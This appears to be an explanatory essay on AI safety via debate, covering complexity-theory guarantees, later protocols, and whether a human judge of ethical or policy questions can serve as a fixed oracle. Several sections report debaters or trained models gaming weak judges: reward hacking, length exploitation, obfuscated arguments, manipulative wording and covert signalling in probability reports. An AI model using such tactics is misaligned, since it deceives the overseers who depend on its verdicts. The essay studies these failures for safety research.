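# Whether the complexity-theoretic guarantees for AI debate hold on ethical and policy questions

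## The debate game and the PSPACE result

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge decides which has won, and a training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of ordinary training by human feedback, in which people rate what a system produces. A rater who doesn't fully understand the task may be unable to tell a sound plan from one with a subtle flaw. In a debate, the opposing system has an incentive to point out the flaw.

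The proposal came with a theorem from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. According to the theorem, by listening to two much stronger debaters, a judge with little computing power can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. Later researchers have strengthened the result several times. Every version concerns questions with a fixed standard of correctness, but people also want help with questions whose standard is disputed, such as whether a law is fair or a policy just. How much of the guarantee applies to these questions depends on its exact terms.

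### The rules of the game

The simplest debate has five steps:

1. Both systems, which the literature names Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each side maximizes its own chance of winning.

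Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick whichever side said the most useful true thing. One of their sample questions is whether to interview a job candidate, given a résumé and links to past work. Unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest, neither side is assigned a position, and both may defend the same answer. After training, the system can skip the debate and give the answer it would have opened with. To save human time, a model that predicts the judge's decisions can also do most of the judging.

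The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as empirical, so it may hold for only some judges and questions. If it holds, they hope that both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own).

Their worked example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge would pick Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Even if the judge already feels sure, the debate continues until one side resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. A judge who feels sure early may have forgotten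 about the passport or not know about the expedited service.

The debate leaves out many considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. The complete case for one destination would be a huge tree containing every consideration, every reply to it and every reply to those replies. A debate follows a single branch. If both sides are strong, each steers towards the branch that hurts the other most, so the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. This is also why a debater who switches answers must lose. If Alice abandoned Alaska for Hawaii in her second statement, she would be conceding that she could not defend Alaska against Bali. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end.

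### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size *n* of the input. Theorists treat polynomial growth, such as *n*² or *n*³, as manageable. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon exceeds what any computer can handle. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed group by looking up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible one. Whether P and NP are the same class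 was still unknown when Fortnow wrote on December 3, 2026.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can reuse memory but not time, so a program with a small memory may run for exponentially many steps. A typical problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves. A program can solve this by trying every line of play in turn while storing only the current one. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and complexity theorists widely expect it to be much larger than either.

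### From one speech to many

To connect debate with these classes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a predicate H, a function that outputs yes or no for every input. H takes the question and the speeches as input, runs in polynomial time, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

With no speeches at all, the judge answers alone by computing H(q) for the question q. That covers the problems in P. Now let Alice make one speech x in favour of "yes". If she plays perfectly, the judge ends up accepting exactly when

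∃x H(q, x) = 1,

or in words, there is an x such that H accepts. This is NP, with x as the evidence (the list of 300 friends, say). If Bob may answer with a speech y, Alice needs an opening that survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

there is an x such that for all y, H accepts. The vacation question has this form if the judge can rank any two destinations: there is a destination x such that for every rival y, the judge prefers x. Unless Alice opens with the best one, Bob names a better one and wins.

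Every further speech adds another "there is" or "for all" and moves the debate up one level in the polynomial hierarchy. The theorem is that if the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem L in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves L.

A halving trick explains why. Take a program that uses little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any judge could follow. A snapshot of its memory at any one moment is still short. Alice claims that the program ends in "yes", and she states the snapshot at the halfway point. If her claim about the ending is false, at least one half of the run cannot go as she says, and Bob names that half. They repeat this on the half he names, and after 100 rounds they are disputing a single step, which H checks against the program's rules. Conversely, a program with polynomial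 memory can work out who wins any such debate by trying every line of play one at a time, just as with the board game, so debates of this kind cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE.

The mathematics predates its use in AI debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful debaters convincing a polynomial-time judge to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues.

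### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the trick with the question of how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number. The range from 1 to 16, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), is enough to show how it works. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split that total between the lower and upper halves of the range, Bob challenges one half, and she splits her count for that half in the same way.

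| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 9, 0 for 10 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge tests that one number, finds that 9 = 3 × 3, and awards the debate to Bob. Alice would have lost however she divided the count, because the two parts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one part is wrong, and Bob can keep challenging a wrong part until only one number is left. If she had said six and divided the count honestly, every challenge would have ended at a true claim about a single number.

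Theorists call these two properties completeness, which means that the honest side wins when the claim is correct, and soundness, which means that a false claim loses no matter how its defender argues.

The judge does four additions and tests one number for primality. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would do 100 additions and still only one test. The debaters do far more work, because Bob needs the true counts to know which half is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding these counts takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* bits, or about a quadrillion steps at *n* = 100.

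### What the proof assumes

The proof requires a judge who never errs. Suppose the question is how many primes there are between 1 and 16, and the judge believes that 9 is prime. Alice then wins by answering seven. The correct answer, six, would lose because Bob could narrow the dispute to the claim that 9 is not prime, which this judge rejects. The debate still gives the correct count of the numbers between 1 and 16 that this judge would call prime.

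In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues tested the game with an imperfect judge. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from a handful of pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. An honest program and a lying one, which had to name its false digit in advance, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that succeeded clustered where the judge was weak, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

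The proof also treats the judge H as fixed, and it lets the mathematician choose H to suit the problem. The mathematician starts with a problem L and its correct answers, then picks a judge whose decisions lead to those answers. A human judge is whoever is available, and perfect play leads to whatever answers that person's decisions imply. Those answers are correct only if the person's decisions have the connection to L that the proof builds in, and they may not.

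Finally, the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Irving and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They list the error-free judge and the unlimited debaters among the simplifications for later theory to remove, and they call their complexity arguments "analogies only" because they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They draw a more modest conclusion from the theorem, that in principle debate could be limited only by the strength of the models and their training, and not by the weakness of the supervisor.

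### Later theorems

Much of the later theory deals with debaters whose computing power is limited. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a small number of human judgments, modeled as answers from a black box. The protocols require the honest debater to be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

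Debates that break a question into parts avoid that burden but are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent knows there is an error but cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the opponent, called the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims instead of picking out the faulty one. The prover then has to show that some probability is wrong. The guarantee that an honest prover wins requires stable arguments, meaning roughly that small errors about the parts rarely change the conclusion. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it. In this protocol, the estimator's winning strategy may depend on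 how the prover plays. Li and colleagues have since found a protocol for the same class of problems in which each side has an honest strategy that works against any opponent.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort by a problem's debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to decide every case correctly. They prove that the problems for which this number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the program a short piece of advice that depends only on that length.

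Cross-examination reduces how much the judge has to read. Alice writes out the judge's computation as a circuit of simple logic gates and states the output of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose stated output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three of Alice's values, which is log₂ *m* + 3 bits for a circuit of *m* gates. For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20 queries. That figure fits a circuit about as large as the input, and a circuit with a trillion gates would still need only about 43. However, they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and everybody must know in advance what each gate should do. They list as an open problem how the count changes when some of the steps are questions about human values.

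### Whether trained debaters find the winning strategy

The existence of a winning honest strategy does not guarantee that training will produce debaters who play it, just as a forced win may exist in a chess position that no player has ever understood. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees stable convergence for systems that learn by playing against themselves. In one failure they describe, both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. They also concede that their hope for honest behaviour near the optimum, rather than exactly at it, is "far from a solid argument".

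*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) turns this gap into a mathematical problem. In its model, a new question arrives each round, a Proposer defends an answer, a Responder attacks it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only a set of rules that includes the judge's decision rule, and they never see the correct answers. The paper measures success by how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

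One of their examples has a single question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. If the Proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says. After the other argument, the judge adopts the Responder's view. The Proposer knows neither the correct answer nor which argument is decisive, so it starts by guessing both at random. Suppose each debater minimizes its worst-case number of lost rounds, as earlier theory would suggest. A Responder facing a perfect Proposer loses every round, so by this measure all Responder strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with the Proposer. One time in four, the Proposer opens with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the Responder always agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer, and because the Proposer hasn't lost, it repeats that answer forever. Over T rounds, the expected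 number of mistakes is at least T/4. If the Responder's objective instead counts only the rounds it could have won, it objects every time, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which opposing debaters can still be wrong in half of all rounds even with the improved objective, while debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge would accept make at most one mistake. Judge errors can also cause more mistakes in debate than in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels and *k* corrupted rounds lead to about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. In debate, for some families of judges, a learner need make only *d* mistakes when all the verdicts are sound, but *k* misjudged rounds lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. These constructed worst cases show that training may not find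 honesty even when honesty wins, but they do not show how often this happens in practice.

The best experimental evidence so far is encouraging but limited. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the known correct answers.

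But in early runs without a word limit, the critic's texts grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain its points. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They could detect the exploitation and confirm that the limit fixed it because the debated problems had known answers.

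An honest debater that wins with the correct answer can still choose which evidence to use when more than one set would prove its case. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. If the bridge is unsafe, a debater can prove it with accurate evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, without hearing the other side of that question. In a public policy dispute, that view could matter as much as the verdict.

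Holland and colleagues make this precise in the 2023 protocol, where Alice reports a probability at each step of a long computation. They let her shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact. If the shifts stay below a certain size, an honest opponent almost never has grounds to object, and Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. But the signal accumulates over the steps until the transcript reveals much of the hidden fact. As a partial remedy, they let the opponent object to a persistent drift across many steps as well as to a single bad report. A debater whose shifts exceed the new, lower threshold then wins with probability at most 1/150, while one who doesn't shift reports still wins a correct case with probability at least 3/5. The judge must check more, and the guarantee covers only this way of signalling.

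All of this theory takes H as given. In the prime-counting debate, H is a test that anyone can run, and in the vacation debate it is the traveller's own ranking of destinations. In Lechner and colleagues' model, each valid judge determines exactly one set of correct answers, and a different judge may determine a different set. If two judges disagreed about whether 9 is prime, we could use arithmetic to decide which of them to use. It is less clear what H would be when the question is whether a policy is just.

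## Human judgment as an oracle

Nobody has a program that tests whether a policy is just. Theorists therefore model the task as a computation that can ask a person questions, and they assume nothing about how the person arrives at the answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this approach in their 2023 paper. Their motivating example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. People have to interpret such texts, in the worst case a judge in a courtroom, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Training the system therefore requires checking that every passage of a very long document is correct, where correctness is "defined by human judgement". Paying experts to read a whole law to score one training example would cost far too much. The protocols are designed to reach the verdict that a full reading would give while asking a person only a few questions.

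### Machines that ask questions

An oracle is a black box that answers single questions. Formally, it is a function H (O in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' notation) that takes a string of some length *l* and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. In the 2018 theorem, H took the whole debate as input and determined who won. Here H answers a narrower question, such as whether one clause of a bill is fair.

An oracle machine M is an ordinary program that can also write down a question z and receive the answer H(z) in a single step. M cannot see how H produces the answer. M(H) means the program M running with H's answers.

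In practice, M would be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run a statistical analysis. Much of this is routine, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires a query to H. The oracle can also represent other outside sources, such as search results or sensor readings.

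For an ethical example, suppose a bill has 300 clauses. M queries H on whether each clause is morally acceptable, then outputs yes if every answer is yes and no otherwise. Running M takes 300 human judgments. A more thorough M might query H on how each clause affects each group of people, which could take millions of judgments.

In complexity theory, a language is a set of strings, and here it is the set of questions whose correct answer is yes. M decides the language L with oracle H if, for every question x,

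M(H) outputs 1 on x ⇔ x ∈ L.

In the example, L is the set of bills in which this particular judge finds every clause acceptable, so L depends on H. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) builds in this dependence by defining a relativized language as a collection of languages, one for each function that could serve as the oracle.

A debate now has three programs, all of which can consult H. Alice argues that x is in L, and Bob disputes it. The third is the verifier, a simple procedure that applies the rules and puts questions to the judge. Unlike in the original game, Alice and Bob have fixed sides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express completeness and soundness as probabilities. A protocol decides L with completeness *c* and soundness *s*, where *c* is above 1/2 and *s* is below it, if two conditions hold:

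- **Completeness:** if x is in L, the verifier accepts with probability at least *c* when the honest Alice debates any opponent, however much computing power the opponent has.
- **Soundness:** if x is not in L, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s* when the honest Bob debates any opponent, again with unlimited computing power.

If H always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocols achieve *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the honest side always wins. Soundness depends on Bob being honest and capable, because a false claim can pass if he overlooks Alice's errors.

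To consult H, the verifier asks a real person, while Alice and Bob predict what that person would say, using what they learned from their training data and earlier debates. Only the verifier's questions take up human time. After training, the debate still runs, but the debaters' predictions replace H and nobody consults a person. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

According to Li and colleagues, all theoretical work on debate so far has modeled human judgment as a black box. They also prove a lower bound on the resources that debates of this kind require.

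### Checking one step

The simplest protocol for an oracle that never varies its answers uses cross-examination:

1. Alice writes out the entire computation of M on x, including every question to H and the answer she expects from H. The last entry is M's output, which she says is yes.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, along with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks whether the step follows from them. If the step is a question to H, the verifier asks the judge. Alice wins if her entry is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

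This resembles the circuit game from the later work on debate query complexity, except that a step can now be a human judgment. In general, cross-examination lets the parties question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent. With a language model, this only requires running the same model again without the earlier messages. In this protocol, Alice must commit to a complete record before she knows which step Bob will choose.

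If the correct answer is yes, the honest Alice writes the true record, and any entry Bob names passes. If the correct answer is no but Alice's record ends in yes, at least one of her entries must fail to follow from the ones before it, because a record in which every entry followed would be the true record, which ends in no. Bob runs M himself and finds such an entry. The verifier judges it against Alice's own earlier entries, so it never has to determine whether those were right.

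If the judge would reject clause 212 of the bill, for example, Alice can still end with yes in two ways. She can write that the judge accepts the clause, in which case Bob names that entry and the verifier asks the judge about it. Or she can record the rejection but combine the answers wrongly, in which case Bob names the faulty step and the verifier can check it without asking anyone.

If M takes T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to T log T. The verifier does work proportional to *l* log T and queries the judge at most once, whether M would have needed 300 human judgments or three million.

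Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to tasks where the AI system must produce the solution itself, such as drafting a law. Alice first produces a proposal w, which can include both the draft and an argument for it. The debate is then about whether M(H) accepts w. In this version, x is in L if M(H) accepts at least one w of reasonable length.

### Why one AI system is not enough

A second debater takes extra resources, and one of the two debaters must be honest. Complexity theory has results that need only one untrusted party, called a prover. According to the theorem IP = PSPACE, a verifier with little computing power can check any claim in PSPACE by tossing coins and questioning an all-powerful prover. According to the PCP theorem, a prover can rewrite the evidence for any claim in NP so that a verifier who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of catching a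 false claim. If these results applied to human judgment, one AI system could prove to us that a bill was acceptable, and we would not need the second debater, Bob.

But these theorems can fail once the computation consults an oracle. In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle.

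Their example can be restated with a judge who can answer any of 2ⁿ yes-or-no questions. The problem is to decide whether the total number of yes answers is odd. A program with little memory can do this by going through all the questions and tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. A verifier with polynomial time can ask only a tiny fraction of them, so there is some question q that it will probably never ask. If two judges agree on everything except q, the total is odd for one and even for the other. Any speech that convinces the verifier in the odd case would work almost as well in the even case, because the verifier is unlikely to ask q. The verifier must therefore be unreliable for at least one of the two judges.

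Two debaters can solve the same problem by halving the list, as in the prime-counting game, except that Alice states only whether the count in each half is odd or even. With *n* = 20, the list has 1,048,576 questions, and after 20 rounds the verifier has to ask the judge only one of them.

Bob helps because he knows where the error is. Chang and colleagues also analyze a verifier that has no Bob and picks a half by tossing a coin. In the example, that verifier catches a lying Alice only if all 20 tosses point to the half with the error, a chance of about one in a million. Russell and Sundaram (1993) found the same pattern in general in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*. Debates between two capable players can decide everything in PSPACE for every oracle, as long as the verifier can read the whole debate. If the second player speaks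 at random, debates can decide only what a single prover could establish.

The single-prover theorems fail because their proofs use algebra. To prove IP = PSPACE, mathematicians rewrite the computation as a polynomial. For instance, "x and y" becomes the product xy, which equals 1 only if x and y both equal 1. The verifier then evaluates the polynomial at randomly chosen numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim about the polynomial almost always fails the test.

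For this test, the verifier needs a value for every part of the computation at the chosen numbers, including the parts that come from the oracle. Suppose a judge answers yes (1) to question 0 and no (0) to question 1. The line through these answers is 1 − x, which equals −2 at x = 3. The judge cannot supply this value, because there is no question 3 and the judge answers only yes or no. With longer questions, computing such a value can require the judge's answers to every possible question.

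Fortnow gives evidence for this diagnosis in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*. He shows how to extend any oracle so that it also supplies these in-between values, and proves that IP = PSPACE holds for the extended oracle. The difficulty therefore comes from the form of the oracle's answers, however complicated the judgments behind them, and human judges provide only the plain answers.

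Fortnow also constructs an oracle for which the PCP theorem fails, even if the verifier may read *n*ᵏ bits of the proof, for some fixed *k*, instead of three. The counterexample is the problem of deciding whether the oracle accepts at least one string of length *n*²ᵏ. The obvious proof is the string itself, but it is too long for the verifier to read, and the bits the verifier does read can direct it to only a tiny share of the possible strings. Similarly, the evidence that a bill would treat somebody unacceptably is a description of that person's case, and a judge cannot assess the case from three bits of the description.

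This limit also applies to debates. Russell and Sundaram show that if the verifier may read only *n*ᵏ bits of the debate, with *k* fixed, then for almost every oracle, debates cannot decide every problem in PSPACE. This is compatible with the protocol above, where the verifier asks the judge only one question but must read all of it, even if it is a moral question that takes fifty pages to explain.

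One prover is sometimes enough. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that a single prover can convince the verifier if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check the record, and in their most efficient protocol the number of questions to the oracle is proportional to 1/ε. They consider robustness a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a handful of their answers means little. But the procedure for the 300-clause bill is not robust, since a single rejected clause changes the result, and many people would want it to if that clause permitted torture. They also cover oracles that a low-degree polynomial can represent, but nobody has such a polynomial for a person's moral views.

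Chiesa and colleagues instead have the oracle attach a cryptographic signature to each answer. In one of their examples, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgment of the medical records. If the physician signs each judgment, a single AI system can prove, without revealing the records, that it followed the procedure and that every answer came from the physician. But the signature shows only that this physician gave this answer, and another physician could sign the opposite one.

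### Two judges with opposite views

Because the debate theorem holds for every oracle, we can apply it to people without first having a mathematical model of how they think. For the same reason, it cannot tell us which person to ask. The theorem for the cross-examination protocol has this form. For every oracle H and every question x:

- if M(H) outputs yes on x, the honest Alice wins against every opponent;
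- if M(H) outputs no on x, the honest Bob wins against every opponent.

Now suppose clause 212 of the bill allows hospitals to take organs from anyone who has died without registering an objection. Maria thinks the state may presume consent because this saves patients' lives. Daniel thinks it is wrong to take organs without explicit consent, whatever the benefit. Both find the other 299 clauses acceptable. We run the protocol on the bill twice, once with each of them as the judge.

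| | Maria as judge | Daniel as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the clauses | Yes to all 300 | Yes to 299, no to clause 212 |
| Output of M(H) | Yes | No |
| Side that can always win | Alice | Bob |
| Result if Bob names clause 212 | The verifier asks Maria, who says yes, and Alice wins | The verifier asks Daniel, who says no, and Bob wins |
| Verdict on the bill | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

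Both debates are complete and sound. In Maria's debate, the claim that the bill is acceptable is correct by the definition of L, and the honest side wins. In Daniel's, the claim is incorrect by the same definition and loses however Alice argues. The verdicts contradict each other as statements about the bill, but they are mathematically consistent because M decides a different language with each person's answers, and the bill belongs only to the one it decides with Maria's.

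Nobody can therefore use the theorem to show that Maria is a better judge than Daniel. The only fact about Maria that the proof uses is that she gives a definite yes or no to each question, which is also true of Daniel. Any argument from the theorem to Maria's verdict would work equally well for Daniel's, or for that of a judge who approves a clause whenever it has an even number of letters.

As Fortnow recounts, Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle for which P equals NP and another for which they differ. A proof that works for every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP. Likewise, "this bill is acceptable" is true with Maria as the oracle and false with Daniel, so a proof that works for every oracle cannot settle whether the bill is acceptable. To choose between them, we need a premise about the judges themselves, such as that Daniel has misunderstood what the clause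 does, or that consent matters more than Maria thinks.

Another debate to settle whether Maria or Daniel has the better view of consent would also need a judge. If either of them judged it, the protocol would give the answer that follows from that person's own views.

The theorem also does not specify which M to use. Suppose M instead accepts any bill with at least 270 acceptable clauses. Daniel's debate now ends in yes, and his disagreement with Maria does not affect the verdict. Whoever writes M has to decide before the debate begins whether one seriously wrong clause is enough to reject a bill, and that is a moral question.

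The theorem guarantees that the verdict matches M(H). If Maria is the judge and her answers stay the same, even a brilliant debater cannot make the protocol return the verdict Daniel's answers would give. Nor can Alice win by misreporting what Maria thinks or by making a mistake in the routine steps. This is a strong guarantee if M needs millions of judgments, since Maria has to answer only one question.

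*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the debate proofs as treating human judgments "as defining what is correct". The paper's own model instead assigns every statement a truth value that doesn't depend on the person who checks it, and that person can make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, an organizer checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If two talks are in the same room at the same time, the schedule has a conflict whether or not the organizer notices.

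This lets us say that a judge has accepted something false. But the model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and it needs a limit on how often the person makes mistakes. To apply it to the organ donation clause, we would have to know that there is a correct answer about presumed consent and how often Maria or Daniel gets such questions wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they list fallible judges as an open problem. If H defines what is correct, H cannot be wrong, so we need some other standard to call one of its answers a mistake.

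### What it means for a judge to be fixed

Maria's debate was faithful to Maria because her answers stayed the same throughout. By definition, an oracle's answer depends only on the question. The same question must get the same answer at the start and at the end of the debate, whoever asks it and whatever anyone has said before. If the judge is unsure, the theory requires only that the probability of a yes stay the same. The choice of questions, though, can depend on what came earlier. For instance, M can choose to ask about a clause's side effects only if the judge has accepted its main purpose.

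The proof uses this requirement for both debaters. An honest Alice writes yes for a clause because the judge would say yes, and she wins only if the judge still says yes when the verifier asks. An honest Bob names a clause because the judge would say no, and he needs the judge to still say no when the verifier asks.

Suppose instead that the judge is Clara, who has no settled view on clause 212. She says yes if she has just heard about patients who died waiting for a transplant, and no if she has just heard about a family who learned only after the funeral that a hospital had taken their son's organs. The rules let each debater make a short speech before the verifier asks her about the clause, so Alice wins if she speaks last and talks about the patients, and Bob wins if he speaks last and talks about the family. Neither has to say anything false, since both stories may be true.

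In this case there is no single H, so M(H) has no definite output on the bill. Clara amounts to two different oracles, one that accepts clause 212 and one that rejects it. The debaters help choose which one the verifier consults, and whether the bill counts as acceptable depends on the order of the speeches.

A mathematician could repair the definition by making the speeches part of the question. Clara's answer is then a function of the clause and everything she has heard, and perfect play leads to a definite winner. The result has the same form as the 2018 theorem, but in that theorem the correct answers were settled before the mathematician picked H. With Clara, we can only define the correct answers as the claims for which Alice has a winning strategy, so completeness and soundness hold automatically.

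The cross-examination protocol gives some protection against this because the verifier can send a single question to a judge who has heard none of the debate. In the caffeine example, the human raters judge whether a particular study has a particular flaw. But the debaters can still influence the answer through how they word the question.

Formally, two wordings of a question are different strings, which an oracle may answer differently. This is harmless if M prescribes every word, because then only one of the strings comes up. But in a drafting task, Alice writes the proposal w, including the argument for it. She might describe clause 212 as "donation by people who chose not to opt out", while Bob would call it "taking organs from people who never agreed". If the judge would accept the clause under her wording but reject it under Bob's, she will use hers.

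Soundness does not help here, because in this version a claim is correct if M(H) accepts at least one w. If some wording gets a yes from the judge at every step, the claim is correct by definition, and Bob has no false step to name. He could object to the wording only if M included a question about whether the description was fair, and the judge's answer to that question could also depend on wording. So when the debaters write the questions, the judge must answer equivalent wordings the same way.

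Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or putting it to several people, and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing works well if odd wordings occasionally mislead the judge in no particular direction, but less well if most natural descriptions of a policy favour one side or if a debater supplies the alternative wordings. Asking several people also changes the oracle. If Maria, Daniel and Clara vote on clause 212, the verdict matches the majority's judgment, and Clara has the deciding vote.

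Isolating the judge from the debate can also make the answers less consistent, because the judge lacks context. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some of the invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Adding context to the question might help, but someone has to choose it. If the debaters do, Clara will again see the stories about the patients and the family.

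The answers also have to stay the same over a whole training run, which may include very many debates, because Alice and Bob learn to predict H from earlier verdicts. If Maria answers the verifier's questions on Monday and Daniel answers them on Tuesday, an honest Alice can lose on Tuesday with a record that would have won the day before. The same can happen if Maria changes her mind halfway through the run.

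Clara might change her answer to yes after hearing about the patients because the story moved her, or because she hadn't known how many people die waiting for a transplant. An oracle cannot change its answer for either reason, but most people would want a judge of moral questions to take new facts into account.

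## First reactions, full deliberation and truth

A judge may change her answer after learning how many people die waiting for a transplant, and might change it again after a year of study. "What the judge thinks" is therefore ambiguous, and so is the claim that a debate's verdict is faithful to the judge. There may also be a correct answer that she never reaches.

### Four things a verdict could match

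Suppose a country is deciding what people who donate a kidney should receive. It is considering four rules:

- Donors receive nothing.
- Donors get back their costs, such as travel and lost wages.
- A public agency pays donors a fixed sum and allocates the kidneys by waiting list.
- Patients pay donors directly, at whatever price they agree on.

The judge is Ruth. A verdict could match any of the following, and each could favour a different rule.

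| What the verdict could match | Definition | Rule in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's immediate answer | What the judge says before hearing any argument | Donors receive nothing |
| The result of the full procedure, M(H) | What M outputs after following every line of argument and asking the judge at every end point | A public agency pays |
| The improved judge's answer | What the judge would say with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no biases | Donors get back their costs |
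| Judge-independent truth | An answer that would stay correct even if every judge, after any amount of thought, rejected it | Patients pay donors directly |

Ruth's immediate answer comes from a feeling that body parts should not be for sale. M follows up this objection and all the others. At the end points, Ruth says that a sale would be wrong because rich patients could buy their way ahead, that a waiting list prevents this, and that a donor who understands the risks consents freely. M combines these answers with her estimate of the lives saved and outputs the public payment.

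With unlimited time, Ruth would notice that she had been picturing a donor with savings, like herself. She would decide that a large payment puts unfair pressure on people in debt, and would allow only the repayment of costs. Now suppose there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and one of them is that adults may sell a kidney on any terms they accept. Then direct payment is the correct rule, even though Ruth rejects it both at first and after full deliberation.

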